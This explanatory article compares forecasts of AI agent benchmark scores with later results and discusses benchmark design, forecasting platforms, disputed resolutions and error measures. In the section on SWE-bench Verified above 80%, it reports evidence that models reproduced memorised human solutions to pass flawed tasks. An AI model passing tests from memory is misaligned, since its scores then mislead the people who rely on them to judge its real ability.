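# How forecasts of AI agent benchmark scores compared with the results, 2023–2025

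## The benchmarks, the forecasters and the terms of a forecast

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools such as a command line, a browser or a desktop, and receives the result of each step before taking the next. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically checked tasks. An agent's score is usually the share of tasks it completes. Because the tasks stay much the same while the models change, anyone can forecast next year's best score and later compare the forecast with the result. Many people did so between 2023 and 2025, including survey respondents, users of prediction sites, statisticians, scenario writers and recruited panels of experts.

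Forecasts of benchmark scores can help AI developers prepare for new capabilities. Many leading developers have committed to choosing safety measures according to what their models can do, as Kwa, West and colleagues note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The record so far is mixed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the median forecast of 421 people surveyed around the start of 2025 was 20 percentage points too low on a hacking benchmark and 7 points too high on a coding one. Understanding these errors requires knowing what the tasks are and how the forecasters arrived at their numbers.

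### One coding task from start to finish

The coding benchmark is SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from real work on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. A user who finds a bug opens an "issue" describing it. Someone then proposes a change to the code in a "pull request", often with new tests to check the fix. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the test files. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

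One of them comes from sympy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that `kernS`, a function that turns text into an algebraic expression, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The error message included the phrase "referenced before assignment", which means that the code had tried to use a variable before giving it a value. The agent gets this report and a copy of the sympy code from before the human fix, but it doesn't get the fix or the tests.

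What happens next depends partly on the scaffold, the program around the model that gives it tools, instructions and sometimes repeated attempts. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a simple scaffold in which the model has a command line and file-editing tools, takes one action at a time, and sees the output before taking the next. The model works in a container without network access, and Epoch AI has deleted the project's later history from it because that history contains the human solution. On the sympy task, a competent agent would run the reported example, see it crash, find `kernS` in the code, change the function so that the variable always has a value, and run the example again.

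Once the agent stops, the benchmark software runs the hidden tests. One of them checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` now returns the expression `2*x/(x-1)`. Other tests, which passed both before and after the human fix, check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The task counts as solved if every test passes, even if the agent's fix looks nothing like the human one. The agent gets no partial credit if any test fails.

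Most SWE-bench tasks involve more searching than this one does. The average codebase has 438,000 lines, and the average human fix changes 33 of them. Claude 2, the best model Jimenez and colleagues tried in 2023, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

Agents failed some SWE-bench tasks because the tasks themselves were flawed. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an issue that mentioned only that a function ignored one of its settings. To pass the hidden test, the agent also had to produce a warning message in the exact wording that programmers had agreed on in a discussion it could not see. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers per task, and dropped any task in which at least one of them saw a serious flaw. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI then chose 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified, the version on which the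 2025 survey respondents made their forecasts. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the full set to 33.2% on the new one. Part of that rise may come from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are still faulty, so the highest achievable score is probably somewhat below 100%.

### Browsers, desktops, hacking and research

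*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests how well agents use websites. It has 812 tasks, set on working copies of common kinds of website, including a shop, a discussion forum and a code-hosting site. If the task is to answer a question, such as "When was the last time I bought shampoo", the checker compares the agent's answer with the right one, using a language model as judge if the wording can vary. If the task is to change something, such as posting a message, a program inspects the state of the site afterwards. People completed 78.24% of the tasks.

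*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on the whole desktop rather than just the browser. Its 369 tasks use ordinary programs such as spreadsheets, email and image editors, which the agent operates by mouse and keyboard from screenshots or a text description of the screen. Each task has its own checking script. For a task about deleting Amazon's cookies, the script fetches the browser's cookies and checks whether any of Amazon's remain. Computer science students who had not seen the tasks before completed about 72% of them, and many people took that figure as the human level to beat.

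Cybench (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) consists of 40 tasks from four professional "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams break into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a secret string, the flag. In one task, the supplied files reveal a username and password, and a login bug lets the attacker skip the one-time code. The agent scores by submitting the flag. Cybench also has a mode that leads the agent through intermediate questions, but the forecasts are for the unguided mode. The fastest human team needed 2 minutes for the easiest task and almost 25 hours for the hardest. Each task is worth 2.5 points, so the survey's 20-point miss equals eight tasks.

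RE-Bench, from the evaluation organisation METR, measures how much an agent improves some starting code, not the percentage of tasks it solves. It consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a piece of graphics-processor code run faster. An agent scores 0 if it makes no improvement and 1 if it matches a skilled engineer's reference solution, and it can score above 1 by beating that solution. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) put the highest possible average at around 2 and report that the median human expert reached 0.66 in eight hours.

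### Time horizon

METR's other measure pools tasks from several sources and expresses the result as a length of time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes with a 50% chance of success. To compute it, Kwa and colleagues paid attention to human speed first. They had professionals attempt most of 170 tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task (for 21 tasks they relied on estimates). They then ran each agent about eight times per task and fitted a curve:

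$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the agent's time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter. If the factor for o3 was five, it would complete 22-minute tasks 80% of the time and, because the curve is symmetrical in $\log t$, nine-hour tasks 20% of the time.

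A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the agent is usually several times faster. It does not mean that the agent can do whatever an office worker does in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the human times to those of a new hire or a contractor who has never seen the project. In one test by Kwa and colleagues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

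Successive doublings of the time horizon are also not equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable, because there are too few tasks of that length.

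### Who makes the forecasts

An open survey is the simplest source of forecasts. The organisers publish the questions, anyone can answer, and they use the median answer as the forecast. The website AI Digest ran the 2025 survey and found most respondents through its newsletter and social media posts. The reward for accuracy was a high place on a leaderboard, which is a weak incentive for someone answering a dozen questions in an evening. Some of the written explanations amounted to "this was a naive guess".

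Prediction platforms do more to reward honest forecasts. On Metaculus, users give a probability for a yes/no question or spread probability over a range of numbers or dates, and can revise their forecast until the question closes. The site publishes a "community prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. It scores users with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get the best average score by stating exactly what they believe. Some plausible rules lack that property, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows with the question of whether a fair die will land on six. If the score were simply the probability given to the actual outcome, someone who answered 5% would average 0.80, while someone who gave the true 17% would average 0.72. Metaculus instead uses the logarithm of that probability, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily enough that the honest answer scores better,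 averaging −0.45 against −0.54 for the 5% answer.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021) argued in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that prizes in Metaculus tournaments gave people a reason to distort their probabilities, because a gambler has a better chance than an honest forecaster of finishing in the top few places. In March 2024 Metaculus began dividing prizes in proportion to the square of each person's total score. It considers this method "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. Questions about AI benchmarks are probably not very independent, since one strong new model can raise every score at once.

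Manifold is a market where traders buy shares that pay out if an event happens. The price serves as the probability, so at 75% a trader pays 75 units for shares that would pay 100. The units are play money that can't be exchanged for cash, so traders compete mainly for prestige. The person who created a question normally decides how it came out, whereas on Metaculus only the site's administrators can.

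To forecast from a fitted trend, a modeller collects past scores, chooses a type of curve and reads off a future value. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of time horizon against release date, and found that time horizon doubled every 207 days. The choice of curve and years is a judgement, but the forecast then follows mechanically. Modellers have no prize at stake, but they stay careful because other researchers can rerun the analysis and later check whether the forecast held.

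Scenario authors and named individuals publish numerical forecasts in essays, posts and stories. The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, a dated narrative of rapid AI progress that the forecaster Eli Lifland co-authored. These authors risk their reputations, but a striking forecast can attract attention long before anyone can check it. If an author gives a single figure without a range, readers have to guess how confident the author was.

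In a recruited panel, unlike an open survey, the organisers choose whom to ask. They may pick AI specialists or superforecasters, people who were consistently accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The case for using superforecasters rests largely on work by the political scientist Philip Tetlock, who showed that pooled forecasts could beat those of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Those forecasts were about geopolitical questions, and skill at answering them may not carry over to predicting benchmark scores. Panellists have a track record to protect, and often a professional reputation too.

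### Reading a forecast

The survey question on Cybench illustrates the usual terms. The starting score, the best known score when the forecast was made, was 35%. The median forecast, which half of the respondents were below and half above, was 62%. The resolution, the official decision on the actual result, was 82%. The starting score was only the best known to the organisers. A US government institute had already measured 45%, but they were unaware of it when they wrote the question.

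A forecaster can show how confident they are in their median by adding an 80% interval, a range that they think has an 80% chance of containing the result. If they judge their uncertainty well, about four in five of their intervals will contain the result. If all of them do, the intervals are too wide. Metaculus instead marks the 25th and 75th percentiles, which enclose only half of the probability, so its ranges look narrower than an 80% interval for the same beliefs. The spread between different people's medians doesn't show how confident each person is, because a crowd can agree closely on a number that each member feels very unsure about.

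A forecast question can also fix either the date or the level of performance and leave the other open. "What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?" fixes the date. Kwa and colleagues instead fixed a horizon of one month of work, or 167 hours, and extended their trend to get a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Going from o3's horizon of 110 minutes to 167 hours is a factor of 91, or six and a half doublings, which takes about 3.7 years at 207 days per doubling. Counting from o3's release in April 2025 gives the end of 2028. O3 was above the long-run trend line, so starting from the line gives a later date.

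Forecast errors are measured in points when a question asks for a score and in months when it asks for a date. Converting between the two depends on how fast scores are rising. Cybench's best score rose 47 points in roughly a year, or about four points a month, so a forecast that was 20 points too low was also about five months too slow. On a benchmark near its ceiling, where scores rise by a point a month, an error of only five points would also equal five months. Yes/no questions provide less information. If a market puts the chance of passing 80% by December at 60%, the traders' median forecast is above 80%, but how far above cannot be determined from the price alone.

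## Settling the actual score and measuring the error

Scoring a forecast requires establishing the actual result and choosing how to measure the forecast's error. Most of the difficulty is in establishing the result, because people have published different "best" scores for the same date on several of these benchmarks, and those scores can differ by as much as the forecast's error.

The scores for 2023 and 2024 come mostly from the researchers who built the benchmarks, the news list on SWE-bench's site and the survey materials of Binksmith and colleagues. From late 2025 the main source is the system card, a report of test results that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, covers four of the six benchmarks. For 2026, Agentpedia and R&D World (2026) took scores from later cards.

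| Benchmark | Best published scores | First score above 90% |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, full set | 1.96% (2023), 12.5% (March 2024), 20% (August 2024) | Not by August 2024 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% (August 2024), 55% (November 2024), 62% (December 2024), 70% (by May 2025), 74.9% (about August 2025), 80.9% (November 2025), 95.5% (June 2026) | Between 23 February and 9 June 2026 |
| OSWorld | 12.2% (April 2024), 24.5% (end of 2024); after a revision of the tasks, 60.8% (July 2025), 72.6% (end of 2025), 85.4% (June 2026) | Not by June 2026 |
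| WebArena | 68.0% (November 2025) | Not by November 2025 |
| Cybench | 45% (end of 2024), 82% on 39 of 40 tasks (November 2025), 100% on 35 tasks (a model of February 2026) | With that model, on 35 tasks |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 (end of 2024), 1.13 on five of seven tasks (end of 2025) | Not a percentage |

### Why one model can have several scores

A benchmark's name often covers several sets of tasks. On 5 August 2024, the leading agents scored 20% on the full SWE-bench and 43% on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset. A forecast of "30% on SWE-bench by August 2024" was therefore 10 points too high for the full set or 13 points too low for Lite. The date of a forecast often shows which set the forecaster meant. A forecast from 2023 can only refer to the full set, because Lite appeared in March 2024 and SWE-bench Verified in August. Such forecasts are still awkward to score because developers soon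 adopted Verified as their standard.

The scaffold can affect a score even more than the set does. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a later one. This problem has persisted as models have improved. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own scaffold and 62.7% with a neutral one, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

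SWE-bench's maintainers keep two rankings for this reason. One accepts any system, and the other compares models that all run in mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines that gives the model little more than a command line. In July 2025 that program reached 65% on Verified, within about ten points of the best system. A question about "the best performance" normally refers to the first ranking. Someone fitting a trend to models may prefer the second, but the maintainers warn in their leaderboard guide that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable.

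Some systems also get more help than others. On WebArena, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 65.3% on its own with general instructions, while a team of agents with instructions written for each website scored 68.0%. Anthropic does not consider the two scores directly comparable. It also replaced GPT-4 as the judge of free-text answers with one of its own models and rewrote the judge's prompt, so a small part of any gain over older WebArena scores could come from the new judge.

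An agent's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Developers write "pass@k" for the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k tries. On WebArena, Opus 4.5 scored 65.3% with one try, 69.5% with two and 72.4% with four. The step limit has a similar effect. On OSWorld, o3 scored from 9.1% to 23.0% depending on how many steps it could take.

The organisers of the 2025 survey had different rules for different benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified they accepted only single attempts, because a working programmer can't consult the hidden tests to see which of five fixes is right. They therefore rejected the 71.7% that OpenAI had announced for o3 in December 2024, which they understood to be a best-of-five score. On RE-Bench they accepted a starting score of 0.61, based on the best of 128 half-hour attempts at each task, because the whole run cost less than the human experts' time.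 Both rules are defensible, but others did not follow the first. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, for example, counts progress on SWE-bench Verified from 72%.

The score also depends on who runs the test, because developers often leave out tasks that don't work on their machines. GPT-5's score covered 477 of the 500 Verified tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's covered 489. A model that scores 75% on 477 tasks has solved about 358 of them, so its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2%. The effect is probably much smaller in practice. Epoch AI excludes 16 tasks from its own runs and calculated that excluding them would change GPT-5 Mini's score on the maintainers' ranking by a tenth of a point.

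Independently run scores can also change when the evaluator changes its setup. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits, and the same models scored significantly higher. Mixing sources within one forecasting question is a bigger problem. On FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark in the 2025 survey, the starting score of about 24% came from OpenAI's internal tests, but Epoch AI's tests decided the result. Epoch AI's best score for o3 was 18.7%, so forecasters started from a higher score than Epoch AI's tests would have given them.

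### OSWorld had two results and a new set of tasks

Epoch AI first reported the best OSWorld score at the end of 2025 as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The first figure was Opus 4.5's average over five runs, with one attempt per task and up to 100 steps. The correction raised the error of the survey's median forecast from about 6 points to about 13. It also put the best score above the students' human level of 72.4%, so forecasts that AI would match that level by the end of the year turned out to be correct.

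The same choice of score decided the payout of a play-money market on Manifold. *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* used the survey's question, accepted any method of getting the score and named AI Digest as the authority. It paid out on the 70–80% range on 17 January 2026. If it had settled on 66.3%, the holders of 60–70% would have won.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, a blog post that compared the scenario's forecasts with events, needed two corrections on OSWorld. A reader pointed out that the scenario referred to the original benchmark, while the post had used its successor, OSWorld-Verified. The post's author then found a higher score, above the scenario's projection, from a system that made ten attempts. Making ten attempts can be legitimate if the system chooses one without seeing the checker's results, because it still submits a single answer. Under pass@10,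 a task counts as solved if any of the ten attempts passes the checker.

XLANG Lab, the group behind OSWorld, released a successor benchmark in July 2025 to correct faults in the original. Its *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes two months of work by about ten people to fix some 300 reported problems. Websites had changed or started to block automated visitors. Some instructions were ambiguous. For example, one task required the agent to join two data files but did not specify what to do with the second header row. Some checks rejected correct work, such as a spreadsheet formula that differed from the expected one but gave the same values.

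XLANG Lab and Epoch AI disagree about how much the test changed. XLANG Lab reports that it mainly altered the checks and rewrote instructions only where it had to, in order to keep scores continuous. Epoch AI, which went through every task, found that the July release changed most of the instructions as well as the checks, and that about 10% of the instructions had changed again since then. Another 10% or so of the tasks depend on live websites. On either account, the starting score of 24.5% and the result of 72.6% come from different versions of the test. Most of the fixes removed unfair failures, so they must account for some of the 48-point rise, though surely not most of it.

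This is hard to spot because many people kept calling the new version plain "OSWorld". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 did too, until a correction in February 2026. OSWorld 2.0 followed on 26 June 2026, and Epoch AI treats it as a separate, harder benchmark. It has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Anyone who now forecasts "90% on OSWorld by the end of next year" has to say which of the three they mean.

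### Results from part of a benchmark

Anthropic ran Opus 4.5 on 39 of the 40 Cybench tasks, citing infrastructure and time as the reasons for omitting one. The model's average success rate was 0.82 per attempt. Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who took part in the survey, gives this as 32 of 39 tasks in her blog Planned Obsolescence. Including the missing task would have changed the result little, to either 80% or 82.5%.

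Leaving out a few more tasks does affect the score. Anthropic later ran only 35 of Cybench's 40 tasks, and Opus 4.5 scored 89% on those, seven points higher than before, apparently because it had mostly failed the tasks that Anthropic dropped. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored 100% on the 35. If it had failed all of the other five, it would have scored 87.5% on the whole benchmark, so the date at which agents passed 90% on Cybench depends on the tasks that Anthropic left out.

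RE-Bench is a worse case. The survey asked for the best average on the original seven tasks, but the result of 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's average on five. The estimated maximum scores for the tasks range from 1.25 to 2.53. They average 1.82 across all seven, but the average for five could be anywhere from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are missing. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten Gemini 3 Pro if someone had tested them. The median forecast of 1.1 could easily have looked several tenths off, even though it is within 0.03 of the result used.

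### SWE-bench Verified above 80%

The record on SWE-bench Verified stood at 80.9% from November 2025 into late February 2026, and passed 90% at some point before 9 June. Sources disagree on the exact record, but both reported figures are above 90%. Agentpedia and Digital Applied (2026) report 95% for Claude Fable 5, and Digital Applied cites page numbers in Anthropic's card. CodingFleet states that Anthropic published no such score and gives the record as 93.9%, from the earlier Claude Mythos Preview.

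It is less clear what a score that high measures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved reliably in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They judged 82 of the tasks (59.4%) so flawed that even a perfect programmer would find them extremely difficult or impossible. Like the task with the exact warning message, most of these had a hidden test that required something not stated in the issue.

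Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, so if they were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. A model that scores 95.5% fails only about 22 tasks, so it must pass at least about 60 of the 82. Perhaps the engineers were too strict, and good agents can guess what a test requires. OpenAI also found strong evidence of memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled a setting from the software's release notes. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce pieces of the human solutions from memory.

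OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended that others do the same. A forecast of "above 90% by mid-2026" still counts as correct because it was about the score, but agents may not have reached the level of skill the forecaster imagined.

Other developers have also switched to harder benchmarks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, has no section on SWE-bench Verified, WebArena or Cybench, and instead reports results on tests such as SWE-bench Pro and OSWorld 2.0. Forecasts of scores on the old benchmarks for the end of 2026 may therefore have no new results to be checked against.

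### Five measures of error

Suppose the result is settled. Let $s$ be the starting score, $f$ the forecast and $a$ the actual score. The simplest measure is the error in points:

$$e = a - f$$

A positive error means that the forecaster underpredicted progress. Percentage points are easy to understand and are the right unit to start with, but they count equal gains the same anywhere on the scale. Going from 50% to 60% is usually easier for an agent than going from 85% to 95%, when only the hardest tasks remain.

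The error in log-odds corrects for this:

$$e_{L} = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{f}{1-f}$$

A forecast of 90% misses by 10 points if the result is 80%, and so does a forecast of 50% if the result is 60%.

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = 1.39 - 2.20 = -0.81$$

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} - \ln\frac{0.5}{0.5} = 0.41 - 0 = +0.41$$

On this scale the overprediction is twice as large as the underprediction, because the failure rate differed from the forecast by a larger proportion. In the first case the agent failed 20% of the tasks, double the 10% the forecaster expected. In the second it failed 40%, only a fifth less than the expected 50%.

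An error in log-odds can also be converted into time. Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If the curve is logistic, log-odds rise by the same amount every month. At an assumed rate of 0.2 a month, the first forecaster expected the result about four months too soon and the second about two months too late.

Log-odds exaggerate errors near the ends of the scale. If the forecast is 99% and the result is 95%, the error is −1.65, twice that of the 90% forecast in the invented example, for a miss of four points. A forecast of 100% has an infinite error if the result is any lower. The formula also assumes that 100% is attainable. If the ceiling $c$ is lower, one can replace $1-a$ and $1-f$ with $c-a$ and $c-f$. With a ceiling of 95%, the first error in the example would grow from −0.81 to −1.22, while the second would barely change,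 from +0.41 to +0.43. Errors on nearly solved benchmarks therefore depend heavily on a ceiling that nobody knows exactly. RE-Bench scores can exceed 1, so log-odds do not apply to them unless one first divides the scores by an assumed maximum.

A third measure is the share of the predicted gain that actually happened:

$$g = \frac{a-s}{f-s}$$

The ratio of actual to predicted gain is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0.5 if scores rose half as much as predicted, and 2 if they rose twice as much. It helps distinguish a forecaster who predicted a big change from one who predicted almost none. The AI 2027 scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, so the forecast was 10.5 points too high and only 19% of the predicted gain had happened. If the starting score had been 10%, 86% of the predicted gain would have happened with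 the same error.

This measure's weakness is its dependence on the starting score, which is often the least certain of the three numbers. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and the result was 80.9%. The actual gain was 78% of the expected gain if the starting score was 55%, but only 56% if it was o3's disputed 71.7%. When a forecast is very close to the starting score, a small error can also produce an extreme ratio. For example, a forecaster who predicts a rise of one point and sees a rise of five gets a ratio of 5 for an error of four points.

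The error in months is the deadline minus the date on which the best score first reached the forecast level, so it is positive if scores reached that level early. For a forecast of a date, it is the forecast date minus the actual one. Planners often want this measure because it shows how much less time there was to prepare than forecast. *Checking in on AI-2027* uses it when it concludes that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 came true in September, weeks late.

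But best scores rise in jumps, when someone releases a new model. The median survey forecast for Cybench was 62%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 60%, and then Opus 4.5 scored 82% in November 2025. Going by those two models, agents reached the forecast level less than two months before the deadline. If the best score had instead risen evenly to 82% over the twelve months, it would have reached 62% about six and a half months early from a starting score of 45%, or about five months early from the 35% that the survey organisers gave. Opus 4.5 would also have been the first to reach a forecast of 80%, so that forecast would have had the same error in months as the forecast of 62%, despite being 2 points too low instead of 20. An error in months also takes longer to measure. If a forecast is too high, its final error isn't known until an agent reaches the forecast score, and it will never be known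 if developers abandon the benchmark first.

These four measures all apply to forecasts of a single number, while coverage applies to forecasts given as ranges. If a forecaster gives 80% intervals for $n$ scores and $k$ of the intervals contain the actual score, the coverage is $k/n$, which should be close to 80%. Coverage ignores the width of the intervals, so a forecaster can achieve full coverage with uninformative ones by answering "between 0% and 100%" every time.

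A bigger practical problem is the small number of questions, since the 2025 survey had only five on benchmarks. Even if the questions were independent, the intervals of a forecaster who judged their own uncertainty perfectly would contain three or fewer of the results about 26% of the time, and all five about 33% of the time. One person's coverage on one survey is therefore nearly worthless as evidence of how well they judge their uncertainty. Pooling many respondents helps only to a limited extent, because they all face the same results. The survey collected 130 valid intervals for Cybench, but there was only one Cybench score, and a single surprising model could have put that score outside most of the intervals.

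### How long before the deadline

When people can revise their forecasts, the error depends on which day's forecast is measured. Manifold's OSWorld market ended with 83% on the winning range, but by the end of December most of the relevant scores were already public. The remaining uncertainty was largely about which of them AI Digest would accept.

Another invented case shows how to allow for this. In June the best score on a benchmark is 60%, and a forecaster predicts 70% for the end of the year. On 1 December the best score is 78%, and a second forecaster predicts 78%. The result is 80%. The second forecaster's error is only 2 points and the first one's is 10. But the second could have got the same answer by copying the leaderboard. Copying it in June would have given an error of 20 points, so the first forecaster removed half of the error that a lazy guess would have made. As a formula,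 with $b$ for the best known score on the day of the forecast:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{|a-f|}{|a-b|}$$

The first forecaster gets 0.5 and the second gets 0. A forecaster who does worse than the leaderboard gets a negative number. Like the share of the predicted gain, this measure becomes erratic when scores have barely changed.

A fair comparison uses each forecaster's number as it stood at the same lead time, such as twelve months before the deadline. Even a fixed lead time can be too coarse when scores move quickly. The 2025 survey was open for only seven weeks, from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and during December the best accepted score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55% to 62%. Respondents who answered in January knew about this rise, and about o3. A market price from the last week of 2025 reflected eleven more months of scores, so it should be compared with other forecasts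 from that week.

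## Forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold

Between March 2024 and the end of 2025, users of Metaculus and Manifold forecast scores on SWE-bench, OSWorld, Cybench, RE-Bench and one benchmark that involves web search. Few of these questions attracted more than 25 people. With so few, one person can change the combined forecast a lot, and how much depends on how the site combines its users' views.

### How each site arrives at a number

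On a question about a number or a date, each Metaculus forecaster draws a probability curve over the possible answers. Metaculus keeps everyone's latest curve, sorts the curves from oldest to newest, and gives the $n$th one a weight proportional to $e^{\sqrt{n}}$. It averages the curves with those weights, and the median of the averaged curve is the community prediction. With ten forecasters, the newest curve gets 20% of the weight and the oldest about 2%, while with five, the newest gets 32%.

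On a question with little activity, a carelessly drawn probability curve can affect the combined forecast for months. Metaculus' *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024) opened on 16 August 2024, when the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 33%. Six months later, the combined forecast of its nine users still gave a 7.8% chance that agents had reached 75% before 14 August 2024, two days before the question opened.

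Manifold traders mostly buy from an automatic market maker, a pool of shares that raises the price of a share each time someone buys it. In the simplest kind of market, the pool holds $y$ "yes" shares and $n$ "no" shares, the price of "yes" is $n/(y+n)$, and each trade keeps $y \times n$ constant. Suppose the pool starts with 100 of each, so the price is 50%. A trader who spends 20 units adds 20 shares of each kind to the pool and takes out "yes" shares until the product is back to 10,000. That leaves 83 "yes" and 120 "no" shares, which raises the price to 59%. In a pool ten times as large, the same bet would raise the price only to 51%.

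Traders can also leave standing orders at a fixed price. In Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, one trader offered to buy up to 10,000 units' worth at 59%. The market's 30 traders had traded only about 9,000 units in total by February 2026. An order that large keeps the price from falling below 59% until someone sells enough to fill it, whatever the other traders believe.

### Questions about the end of 2024

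The Metaculus question *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* opened on 24 March 2024, when the best agents solved about one task in seven. "Unassisted" means that the agent must find the files that need changing by itself. The closing median of the 25 forecasters was 30.9%, 1.5 points above the result of 29.4%.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly all of the year's scores were public when the question closed on 31 December. The 25th percentile of the final forecast was 29.44%, almost exactly the result. Most forecasters had probably read the leaderboard and left some room above it in case someone broke the record in the last few days. Metaculus' baseline score gives a rough idea of how they did earlier, since it averages accuracy over the whole time a question is open. The crowd scored 59.1, clearly better than the zero for spreading probability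 evenly over the range, though that baseline is easy to beat.

GAIA is a set of more than 450 questions that agents answer with tools such as web search. The Metaculus user romeodean (2024) collected forecasts from 19 people in *What will be the best score on the GAIA benchmark before 2025?* Their closing median was 65%, and the result was 65.12%. According to Manifold's version of the question, the best score in mid-March 2024 was 32.33%, so a forecast of 65% at that time meant predicting that the score would double. In the last week of December, forecasters only had to look up the current record. The closing median was just as close on romeodean's *What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025?* (2024), at 87.6% against a result of 87.7%, but GPQA is a science quiz with no agent tasks.

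GAIA is also the closest that either site came to a forecast about web agents. Neither site seems to have had a question on WebArena or on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. The record on web use therefore consists of one closing median, from 19 forecasters who could have copied their answers from a leaderboard.

The Manifold question *Will an AI SWE model score higher than 50% on SWE-bench*, which had 16 traders, resolved "no" for 2024. During the year, its creator had asked the traders whether to switch to SWE-bench Verified, another version of the benchmark. Switching would have changed the answer to "yes", because the best 2024 score was 62% on Verified and 29.4% on the full set.

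In September 2024, the 24 traders in Manifold's *SOTA on a SWE-bench [Unassisted] in October 2024* gave a 70% chance that the best score would be between 35% and 60%, and a 26% chance that it would be between 15% and 35%. The range they thought most likely was too high for the full set, where the record was still below 30% at the end of the year, but correct for SWE-bench Lite, on which agents had already reached 43% in August. Some traders very likely confused the two benchmarks.

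### SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* also ran as questions on both sites, so several separate groups answered the same questions. In December 2024, five people had answered the Metaculus question *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*. Their median was 79.8%, with the middle half of the probability between 74.5% and 85.4%. The result was 80.9%, 1.1 points above the median.

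Ten members of a Harvard student group on AI safety answered their own copy of the question on Metaculus (2025) between 9 and 17 February 2025. Their median forecast was 94.2%, which was 13.3 points too high, and the result was far below the middle half of their forecasts (90.5–96.9%). The error in log-odds is −1.34. The students expected agents to fail about 6% of the tasks, but agents failed 19%. The best score that counted at the time was probably about 65%, and forecasting that score would have given a slightly larger error of 16 points. Forecasting the 71.7% that OpenAI had announced for o3 would have given a smaller error of about 9 points.

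In the same week, on 12 and 13 February, Manifold closed the markets it had run in a second currency that winners could exchange for cash, and froze their prices. In the cash version of *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, 15 traders had put 24% on the correct range of 75–85%, 29% on 85–90% and 29% on 90–100%. If the probability is spread evenly within each range, the median was about 86%, or 5 points too high. The stakes were tiny, and one trader complained that "you can only bet pennies".

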